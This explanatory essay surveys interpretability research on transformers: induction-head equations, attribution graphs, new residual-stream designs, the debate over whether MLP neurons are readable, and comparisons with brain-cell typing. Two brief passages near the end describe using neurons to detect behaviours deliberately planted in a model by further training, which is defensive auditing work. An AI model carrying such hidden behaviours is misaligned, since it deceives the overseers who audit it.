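At the final "Aunt", the induction head scores each earlier position $j$. Leaving out terms from other heads, the score is

$$s_j = e_{\text{Aunt}}^T W_{QK}^I\, e_j + e_{\text{Aunt}}^T W_{QK}^I W_{OV}^P\, e_{j-1}$$

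The right-hand term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If training has made $W_{QK}^I W_{OV}^P$ give high values when the two tokens match, the attention score is highest at "Sally", because "Aunt" came just before it. The induction head attends there and adds $W_{OV}^I x_{\text{Sally}}$ to the stream, which raises the score for "Sally" as the next word.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also fitted the account, since every induction head's tables for matching and copying had strongly positive eigenvalues, as one would expect if tokens mainly map to themselves. The team later found a bug in the code that measured which heads read from which. The corrected results showed that two of the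 induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, but the role of the previous-token head was unchanged.

An observer who saw only attention patterns would probably have missed the mechanism. The previous-token head attends to the previous position whatever the text, and nothing in that pattern suggests that it helps to copy names. The equations also explain why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In a one-layer model, the score at position $j$ depends on the token there and its position, so it cannot depend on the preceding token. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) repeats an earlier claim that for small enough circuits, statements about behaviour become matters of mathematical reasoning, and induction heads in a two-layer model come close to that.

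### Where the expansion breaks down

At every layer, a path can go through any one of $H$ heads or bypass them all, so an attention-only model with $L$ layers has $(1+H)^L$ paths. Two layers of 12 heads give $13^2 = 169$ paths, but 96 layers of 96 heads, as many as GPT-3 has, give $97^{96}$, or more than $10^{190}$. Each path is an exact term, but there are far too many for anyone to read.

Most of these paths may not matter. By Dong and colleagues' formula, $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ of the paths pass through exactly $l$ heads, so only about 42 million of GPT-3's would pass through two heads or fewer. They proved that, under certain limits on the size of the weights, a deep stack of attention layers with no bypass makes the vectors at all positions almost identical, because every layer averages them again. They inferred that models with bypasses rely heavily on short paths and behave like an ensemble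 of shallow networks. But they found that MLP layers slow this collapse, so an interpreter of a full transformer cannot simply ignore the long paths.

The rescaling step in layer normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Before a component reads the stream, the model divides the stream by a measure of its current size, which depends on everything in it. Elhage and colleagues absorbed the rest of layer normalisation into neighbouring weights, but the varying divisor makes it harder to compare paths that go through different layers. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation entirely from the GPT-2 models with some further training. For GPT-2 XL, the prediction error rose by only 0.03. Because these systems are engineered, researchers can change them to make the mathematics simpler.

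The interpreter has no way to multiply out paths that go through the MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. This is because an MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function $f$ to its total input, and $f(a+b)$ is generally different from $f(a)+f(b)$. The equations still show exactly how each token and head contributes to a neuron's input, and in the last layer they show how the neuron's output changes the score of every word. To follow the computation from one MLP layer to the next, the interpreter has to find out what the neurons represent.

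### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, trained to imitate those layers' outputs. The transcoder has up to tens of millions of units, called features, but only a hundred or so are active at each token, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones.

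For a given prompt, they then recorded the attention patterns and rescaling factors and held them fixed, as in the 2021 work. This made the direct effect of one feature on the next linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature, $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight, and $h_t$ is the total input to the target feature. The virtual weight sums all the paths from $s$ to $t$ that go through heads and bypasses. A single backward pass through the model computes this sum without listing the paths. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others in producing a particular output.

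One prompt introduced a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and left its acronym unfinished after the N. The model completed it with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features that promote that word's first letter in the right position.

It is less clear how far one can trust such a graph. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement built with the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, though these excluded prompts on which the original was highly confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add a correction for each prompt to make the outputs match exactly, and mark the corrections in the graph as unexplained errors. For one prompt, which requested malware in scrambled spelling, errors made up nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words. Even when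 the outputs match, the mechanisms may differ. When the team disturbed both the original and the corrected replacement, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

Many of the virtual weights also turned out to be irrelevant. Millions of features share one stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. More of them made sense after the team reweighted the connections by how often the features were active together. The exact weights alone did not show which connections the model uses, so the team also needed recordings of its activity.

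Attribution graphs did worse than the 2021 analysis on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The graph for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly showed that "Sally" in the answer came from "Sally" earlier in the text. It could not show why the model attended to that earlier word, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that this might count as a regression.

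Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to the equation for attention scores. If the stream at each position is a sum of features with activities $a$ and directions $v$, then the score is a sum over pairs of them:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} a_p\, a_q\, \big(v_p^T W_{QK}\, v_q\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

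where feature $p$ is active at position $i$ and feature $q$ at position $j$. In Haiku, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts or uncles. Other heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt by matching first names with the titles before them. When the team suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" in a small share of the heads, Haiku gave generic names for aunts instead.

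The two-step arrangement is the same as in the toy model, and the equation for the scores still applies. But no one could have predicted from the equations that Haiku's attention would pick out the names of aunts and uncles rather than match a repeated word. To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues also had to keep the routes through heads short, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They did this by identifying features at every layer, but their attributions through the MLP layers were then no longer linear.

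The method has carried over well to other transformers. Anthropic released tools for open-weight models, described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same algorithm on Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reports that computing a graph takes between seconds and a minute or two. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also takes images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to a transformer that generates images. In each case, researchers had to train new transcoders and interpret the new features, but they could reuse the algebra.

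### When the engineers change the equations

Knowledge of a design carries over only as long as engineers keep the design, and in some recent models they have changed the residual stream itself. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) proposed a way to train models with several parallel streams, and the company used it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). With the streams as rows of a matrix $X_l$, one layer does this:

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\, F_l(r_l X_l)$$

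The row $r_l$ combines the streams into one input for the layer, the column $w_l$ distributes the layer's output across the streams, and $M_l$ mixes the streams. All three depend on the input. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and so do not transfer directly to models with several.

According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes a different change, called Attention Residuals. Each layer takes a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, $\sum_i \alpha_{l,i} v_i$, instead of adding them equally as a standard transformer does (*Depth Memory*, 2026). The weights add up to one and can differ from token to token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the method.

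The path expansion still works fairly well after both changes. If the interpreter records the mixing weights for a prompt and holds them fixed, each earlier output reaches a later layer multiplied by a single number. With Attention Residuals, that number is $\alpha_{l,i}$. With DeepSeek's streams, layer $i$'s contribution to the input of layer $l$ is multiplied by $r_l M_{l-1} \cdots M_{i+1} w_i$. This is a row times square matrices times a column, so it is also a single number. The old virtual weights remain valid up to this factor, but the interpreter now has to explain why the factor has that value. The factor may often be simple. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that trained models passed their streams along almost unmixed, but cautions that other models might not.

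Attention has changed more. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro use Kimi Delta Attention. Each of these layers keeps a matrix as a running memory. At each token, the layer lets parts of the memory fade and then corrects what remains towards the new token's value. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the equations. What the layer retrieves is still a weighted sum of earlier values, but the weight on an earlier token now depends on all the tokens since, because each of them may have overwritten part of the memory. The score $x_i^T W_{QK} x_j$, which depends on only two positions, therefore no longer describes these layers.

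If engineers publish a transformer's equations, an interpreter can work out what follows from them before seeing any trained weights. Neuroscientists have had to infer the equations of neurons from experiments.

### Equations for a single neuron

The simplest model of a spiking neuron in common use treats it as a leaky container of charge. Let $V$ be its voltage and $s_k(t)$ the train of spikes arriving at synapse $k$, which has strength $w_k$. Then

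$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + \sum_k w_k\, s_k(t)$$

Each incoming spike shifts the voltage $V$, and the shift decays at a rate set by $\tau$. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and $V$ resets. Because the equation ignores the cell's shape, neuroscientists call this model a point neuron. It is about as easy to interpret as an MLP neuron, since the inputs add up below the threshold.

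In real neurons, the dendrites do some of the computing. A detailed model divides the cell into many small compartments, each with its own voltage:

$$C_p \frac{dV_p}{dt} = \sum_m g_{pm}\,(E_m - V_p) + \sum_q g_{pq}\,(V_q - V_p)$$

The $g_{pm}$ are conductances, which measure how easily current flows through each kind of channel in the membrane, and each $E_m$ is the voltage towards which that current pulls. The last sum is current from neighbouring compartments. But many conductances themselves depend on the voltage. One kind of synaptic channel, the NMDA receptor, passes more current when the membrane around it is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The receptor also acts slowly, combining inputs over tens of milliseconds.

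Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much this complicates the neuron's behaviour. They trained artificial networks to predict a simulated neuron's spikes, to the millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. For a point neuron with 100 synapses, a network with a single hidden unit was enough. It learned weights of opposite sign for excitatory and inhibitory synapses, although the synapses were not labelled. The weights also decayed exponentially for older inputs, and the rate of decay gave the constant $\tau$.

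They then turned to a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Fully connected networks, deep or wide, failed to match it despite a thorough search. The team succeeded with a convolutional network, which reuses the same weights at successive moments. It had seven layers of 128 channels each and explained about 95 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019) reported in an earlier summary that one hidden layer was enough when the model cell had no NMDA conductances, so NMDA receptors account for most of the difference.

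The figure of seven layers comes from a network trained to imitate a simulated cell driven by random inputs, not a living one, and another kind of network might have needed fewer layers. But using a simulated cell makes the study more relevant to interpreting an emulation. Researchers had written every equation in the simulation and could have read any variable at any moment. Beniaguev and colleagues still describe such systems of equations as notoriously hard to understand, and they trained the network partly to learn what the simulated cell did.

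### What an emulation's equations would and would not allow

An emulation's equations would describe the program exactly, because someone would have written them, but they would only approximate the brain, especially its slower processes, such as the chemical signals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. An interpreter who wanted to explain the emulation rather than the person it came from could ignore this mismatch.

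Some of the methods used on transformers would then work. In an emulation of point neurons, the interpreter could record every spike and divide any cell's voltage exactly among the synapses that contributed to it. With detailed neurons, they could record the conductances over time and hold them fixed, which makes the compartment equations linear. But as with frozen attention, this would show which currents flowed without explaining why the channels were open. For NMDA receptors, much of the explanation is the activity of neighbouring synapses.

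The expansion into long paths would fail almost immediately in a brain. It works in a transformer because, apart from the rescaling, information can travel from the first layer to the last through additions and matrix products alone. In a brain, a signal that crosses two synapses in succession usually has to make the neuron between them fire, and firing depends on a threshold and on everything else arriving at that neuron. There is therefore no general equivalent of a virtual weight between distant neurons.

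There are also too many paths. The human brain averages about 2,000 synapses per neuron, so roughly $10^{33}$ routes of ten synapses start from any one cell. Many of them loop back, and a signal can go around a loop indefinitely, whereas a transformer's paths for one token end at the last layer. The transformer has the advantage here because engineers chose equations that are mostly linear, and knowing a brain's equations would not on its own give its interpreter the same advantage.

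An emulation's equations might also include much that is irrelevant to the computation, because builders who could not be sure what mattered would have good reason to include every ion channel they could measure. The network that imitated the pyramidal cell ran several orders of magnitude faster than the full simulation, which suggests that predicting the cell's spikes takes far less detail than simulating its membrane. Like a transcoder, the network replaces a difficult part of a model with something that gives similar outputs and may be easier to read. Some of its units were quite readable. One responded mainly to inputs on the branches near the cell body, and another mainly to inputs on the distant tuft of the dendrite. But, also like a transcoder, it may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, and it has 896 channels to interpret for a single cell.

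Full access would at least let interpreters test which details matter. They could remove the NMDA conductances from every cell in an emulated mouse, run it again, and see which abilities survived. No experiment on a living animal could do this so cleanly. But a detail could matter even if removing it changed nothing, because other parts of the brain might compensate. Kamath and colleagues suspected that when they stopped some of Haiku's heads from attending to "Sally", others took over. When they held the attention patterns of the remaining heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

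## Basic units: artificial neurons and brain cell types

An equation for a neuron helps an interpreter only if the neuron is a sensible unit to explain. A unit can be too small to have a function of its own, just as a single letter has no meaning in most words, or it can take part in several unrelated computations. A transformer is already divided into attention heads and MLP neurons, and a brain into cells, which anatomists sort into types. By 2023, many interpreters of language models had given up on single MLP neurons and were training extra networks to find better units. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single neurons too soon.

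### What the design settles about an MLP neuron

Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer with $n$ neurons computes

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

where $f$ applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that puts the neurons in a different order. Because $f$ treats every neuron alike, $f(Pz) = P f(z)$, and therefore

$$(W_{\text{out}} P^{-1})\, f(P W_{\text{in}}\, x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

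A set of $n$ neurons can be ordered in $n!$ ways, and all of them give the same function. Three neurons have six orders. For 10,000 neurons, the number of orders has more than 35,000 digits.

Training starts from random weights drawn from the same distribution for every neuron in a layer, so each neuron in that layer is equally likely to become a dog detector. The design does not guarantee that any neuron will do something a person can name. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify images, and *Curve Detectors*, a study of its neurons that respond to curved lines, points out that training gave the network no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons.

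The equations give some reason to look at neurons rather than at arbitrary mixtures of them. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what they compute, but rotating their inputs and then rotating the outputs back can change the result. Suppose two neurons pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and 0. If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which pass through unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Interpreters say that the neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes their axes different from other directions in the same space, whereas the residual stream has no such axes.

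### How neurons fell out of favour

Early interpreters studied neurons directly. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed finding meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. Many neurons in InceptionV1 suited this approach, but some, called polysemantic neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

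The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose a network stores feature $i$, with strength $a_i$, along a direction $v_i$ of length one. Its activity is the sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, and a later component that looks for feature $i$ reads

$$v_i \cdot \sum_j a_j v_j = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The last term is interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ such directions. It can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in a thousand dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03, so the interference stays small if few features are active at once. By this reasoning, a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

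Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a small example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". But a picture of a cat on a chair makes all three neurons fire, so bread seems to be there too.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Two neurons can each carry a different mixture of the same two features. Both are then polysemantic, but there are no more features than neurons, and an interpreter could separate the features exactly. Finding neurons that respond to unrelated things is therefore weak evidence that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

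If superposition is common, the interpreter has to unpack the features before studying them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that takes in activity $x$ from the model, expands it into a much longer list of features $u$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$u = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, u + b$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function that sets most features to zero. Training lowers the rebuilding error together with a penalty on activity in the list, for example

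$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |u_k|$$

so that only a few features are active for any input. Many of the features turn out to be easy to name. Gorton (2024) took the method back to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found that at least some neurons that had made no sense on their own helped to represent features that did.

Sparse autoencoders have serious weaknesses, however. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that the pressure to keep the list sparse prevents the rebuilt activity from ever quite matching the original. It adds that even a perfect match at a given level of sparsity would not determine the features uniquely, so it is unclear which are real. The mismatch was large in 2024, when *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth,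 or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

Appealing features can also come from an untrained network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures.

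### The return to neurons

Neurons may have seemed like worse units for interpretation than they are because interpreters measured them in the wrong place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared possible units on a grammar task. Llama 3.1 8B had to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The team ranked the units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, set everything else to its average activity, and checked whether the preference remained.

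Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the output of the MLP layer after $W_{\text{out}}$, as it enters the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before $W_{\text{out}}$ and needed circuits only a hundredth as large. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function gives the neurons a privileged basis, whose axes $W_{\text{out}}$ then mixes. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference for a singular or plural verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost abolished it. The neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, and they needed no second network. Geng and colleagues' doubts about faithfulness scores apply to this test too, and choosing a verb's number is a narrow task. Even so, the comparison showed that measuring neurons after $W_{\text{out}}$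 was an error, which could have been found by reading the architecture.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In" who now works at the AI company Goodfire, made a much broader claim. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1. In 2019, he and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the feature there for later neurons to recover. Re-examination showed that no later neuron reads that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that looks like superposition. He also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

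Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the architecture, which let the late layers overflow, and says that weak tools made those layers look even harder to interpret. Engineers have since changed network designs to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained the classifier with these improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

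Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test of superposition. If a network makes single neurons respond to unrelated things when it runs short of neurons, smaller networks should have more of these mixed neurons. He found instead that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

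If this result holds up, engineers made neurons interpretable without meaning to, and an interpreter can tell from the architecture whether individual neurons are worth studying, but not which neuron responds to cars. The result may not generalize, though. The last layer of an image classifier is one step away from a list of named categories, so one might expect interpretable neurons there if anywhere. Language models have no such list, and Cammarata's figures for them are rougher.

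Most current language models use gated neurons. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately and estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Two studies from 2023 found much lower interpretability. In one, the median neuron of a single-layer model scored 0 out of 14, and in the other, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

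Some of the improvement comes from changing what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron would call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalization and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches. This is a reasonable account of how odd combinations arise, but it makes the 90 percent figure depend on how generously one defines "related". He says the figure also depends on thresholds and on how far one looks into weak activations.

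### Goodfire's tests and the replies

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested more precise claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends every token to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

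They next traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model tried to use it in three ways:

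- It told text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- It predicted strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the switched-off neuron repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a repair could undo.
- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass because few random passages mention Colorado, so a description that missed the tornadoes would still score well. The third is harder because a wrong description would be unlikely to produce a record. The second is probably the most informative for an interpreter, and its result is good but limited to strong activations.

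*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token if error was allowed to rise by the same 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

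Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent also depends on which neurons are counted. Its model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the same rule kept about 18 percent of active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. Inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

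The two sets of measurements are compatible, but they matter for different purposes. Answering one narrow question, such as why the model chose "are", may require only a few hundred neurons. Accounting for everything the model does with a single token requires reading hundreds of thousands, and the full account would be long even if each neuron had a short label.

Also in November, two researchers at Anthropic studied both what makes a polysemantic neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for questions about a password-cracking program and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have nothing obvious in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John",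 which is the name of the Gospel's author and part of the program's name, John the Ripper. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not include the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Being "readable" in this sense has limits, because an interpreter who knows that the John neuron promotes "John" still has to explain why it fires for a program and a Gospel.

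In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions, what activated them and what they added, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

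*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports divided reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it amounted to little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because a neuron can have one main job even if no one knows how it does that job or how other neurons use the result. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

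testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what text the Goodfire results rest on. Interpreters mainly want warning of behaviour nobody has seen before, and the most ordinary documents are a poor guide to that. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and asks whether an explanation predicts more than one could guess by reading the prompt. This is a fair demand. An explanation of the John neuron drawn from ordinary text may be correct and still fail on a prompt designed to confuse the model.

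Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. She also cites a Goodfire method for breaking up a model's weights, which found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Her division fits the architecture, since far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions. If she is right, the neurons would be readable, but the stream they communicate through would be hard to read directly.

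### Sorting brain cells into types

Brain cells are more varied than artificial neurons, and each way of sorting them into types needs its own measurements. To sort by gene activity, researchers count the RNA molecules in each cell, which show how active its genes are, and group cells with similar counts. To sort by shape, they look at where a cell's branches go. They can sort by connections only where they have mapped a connectome.

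The fruit fly is the best example. Its optic lobes process signals from the eyes. Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal "parts list" and wiring diagram for a visual system*, sorted about 38,500 neurons, all those that lie entirely within one fly's right optic lobe, into 226 types. They began with types that human analysts had defined by shape, mainly by the layers of tissue in which a cell branches. For every cell, they counted the synapses it makes onto each type and receives from each type, which gives 452 numbers. They compared two cells with counts $u$ and $v$ by the distance

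$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\sum_k \min(u_k, v_k)}{\sum_k \max(u_k, v_k)}$$

This distance is 0 if the counts are identical and 1 if the cells share no partner types. Grouping cells by distance split some of the original types and merged others. That changed the counts, so the team recalculated them and repeated the process.

The procedure is somewhat circular because it defines types by their connections to other types. Matsliah and colleagues therefore checked that almost every cell was closest to the type they had assigned it to. They could also predict a cell's type accurately from a short rule that named five partner types on average. Grouping cells by type reduces the connectome from a table with about 1.5 billion entries to one with 51,076.

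Shape and connections agreed well enough for one to serve as a starting point for the other, although some cells that looked alike had different partners and some that looked different had the same ones. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2021) measured gene activity, shape and electrical behaviour in each of more than 1,300 mouse cells. Broad families of cells differed clearly on every measure. Within a family, however, types distinguished by gene activity often blended into one another in shape and electrical behaviour. A cell's family is therefore a safer guide to these properties than its fine type.

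### What a type predicts about response

In the fly's optic lobe, a cell's function can often be largely inferred from its type. Each eye has about 800 facets, whose light-sensitive cells connect to about 800 cells of type L1. These connect to about 800 cells of type Mi1. Within each type, each cell responds mostly to the image at or near a different point. An interpreter who understands one L1 cell therefore knows what the others do, apart from which point each covers, and modellers can give all the cells of a type the same parameters.

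This suggests that an MLP neuron corresponds more closely to a fly cell type than to a single fly cell. A transformer applies the same neuron at every token position, whereas the fly needs a separate L1 cell for each point of the image. On this view, the 226 types are the units to explain, and the 38,500 cells are mostly copies of them in different places.

The rule is less certain for rare types. Many have only one or a few cells, which are larger and combine information from distant parts of the image. More than half of the 226 types were new, and Matsliah and colleagues inferred their likely functions from similarities in wiring rather than from recordings. They caution that the clusters depend partly on the choice of algorithm.

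Type predicts much less about the excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex. These are mostly pyramidal cells, which make up the large majority of cortical neurons. An interpreter who knows a pyramidal cell's type can infer which cortical layer it probably sits in and where it sends its axon. But in the mouse visual cortex, neighbouring pyramidal cells of the same type can respond best to edges at quite different angles. These cells differ in which inputs they receive and how strong those inputs are, and their type specifies neither.

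Inhibitory cells vary more in gene expression, so one might expect type to predict more about them. In *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, Bugeon, Duffield and colleagues (2022) measured activity and gene expression in the same cells. They used a microscope to record inhibitory cells, which lit up when active, in the upper layers of a mouse's visual cortex. They then sliced the tissue, measured RNA from 72 selected genes, and matched the cells in the slices to the recorded cells. They sorted the cells into 5 subclasses, which they divided into 11 types and then 35 subtypes.

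Responses to visual stimuli differed significantly between the subclasses but not between the finer divisions within them. Stimuli suppressed the cells of one subclass and mostly excited the others. The finer divisions did differ in how their cells' activity changed between rest and alertness. Much of that difference followed a single axis of gene expression, so a cell's position on the axis predicted fairly well whether it would be more active when the mouse was alert.

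A gene-based label can help predict when a cortical inhibitory cell is active, but it doesn't identify the image that drives the cell. In an emulation, interpreters could record every cell's responses anyway, and the labels would be most useful for explaining changes that affect many cells together. Labels would be much less useful than recordings for determining which of two neighbouring pyramidal cells detects a vertical edge.

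### Finding the same unit again

Many cell types recur from fly to fly, but researchers had to compare brains to find out which ones do. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared a complete fly brain with a partial map of another fly's brain. They could match nearly all the neurons in the partial map by shape. However, they could not reliably find about a third of the types proposed from that map alone in the complete brain, so some divisions drawn from one animal evidently did not hold in a second.

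Schlegel and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition of a cell type, as a group of cells that each resemble cells in another brain more than any other cell in their own. Under this definition, a type must appear in more than one brain, which neither genes nor shape can show if researchers have looked at only one individual.

Few MLP neurons pass a similar test. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models with the same design trained from five different random seeds, which set the starting weights. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so they could not match neurons by position. Instead, they ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated how closely the activity of each neuron in one model followed that of every neuron in another. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a consistent counterpart across the models.

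The models were small by current standards, and matching neurons one to one is a demanding test. If one network has a single neuron for cars and another has several for different kinds of car, as happened in Cammarata's classifiers, these neurons may not match closely even though both networks represent cars. Concepts could therefore be shared between models more consistently than individual neurons are, but an interpreter would still have to search for the concepts again in each new model.

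Neurons carry over much better between a model and its descendants. Engineers who train a language model further for a new purpose start from its finished weights, so the neurons keep their positions. Shone and Dunlap found that such training reuses functions the neurons already had. They could compare each neuron with its earlier version and use the differences to find deliberately planted behaviours.

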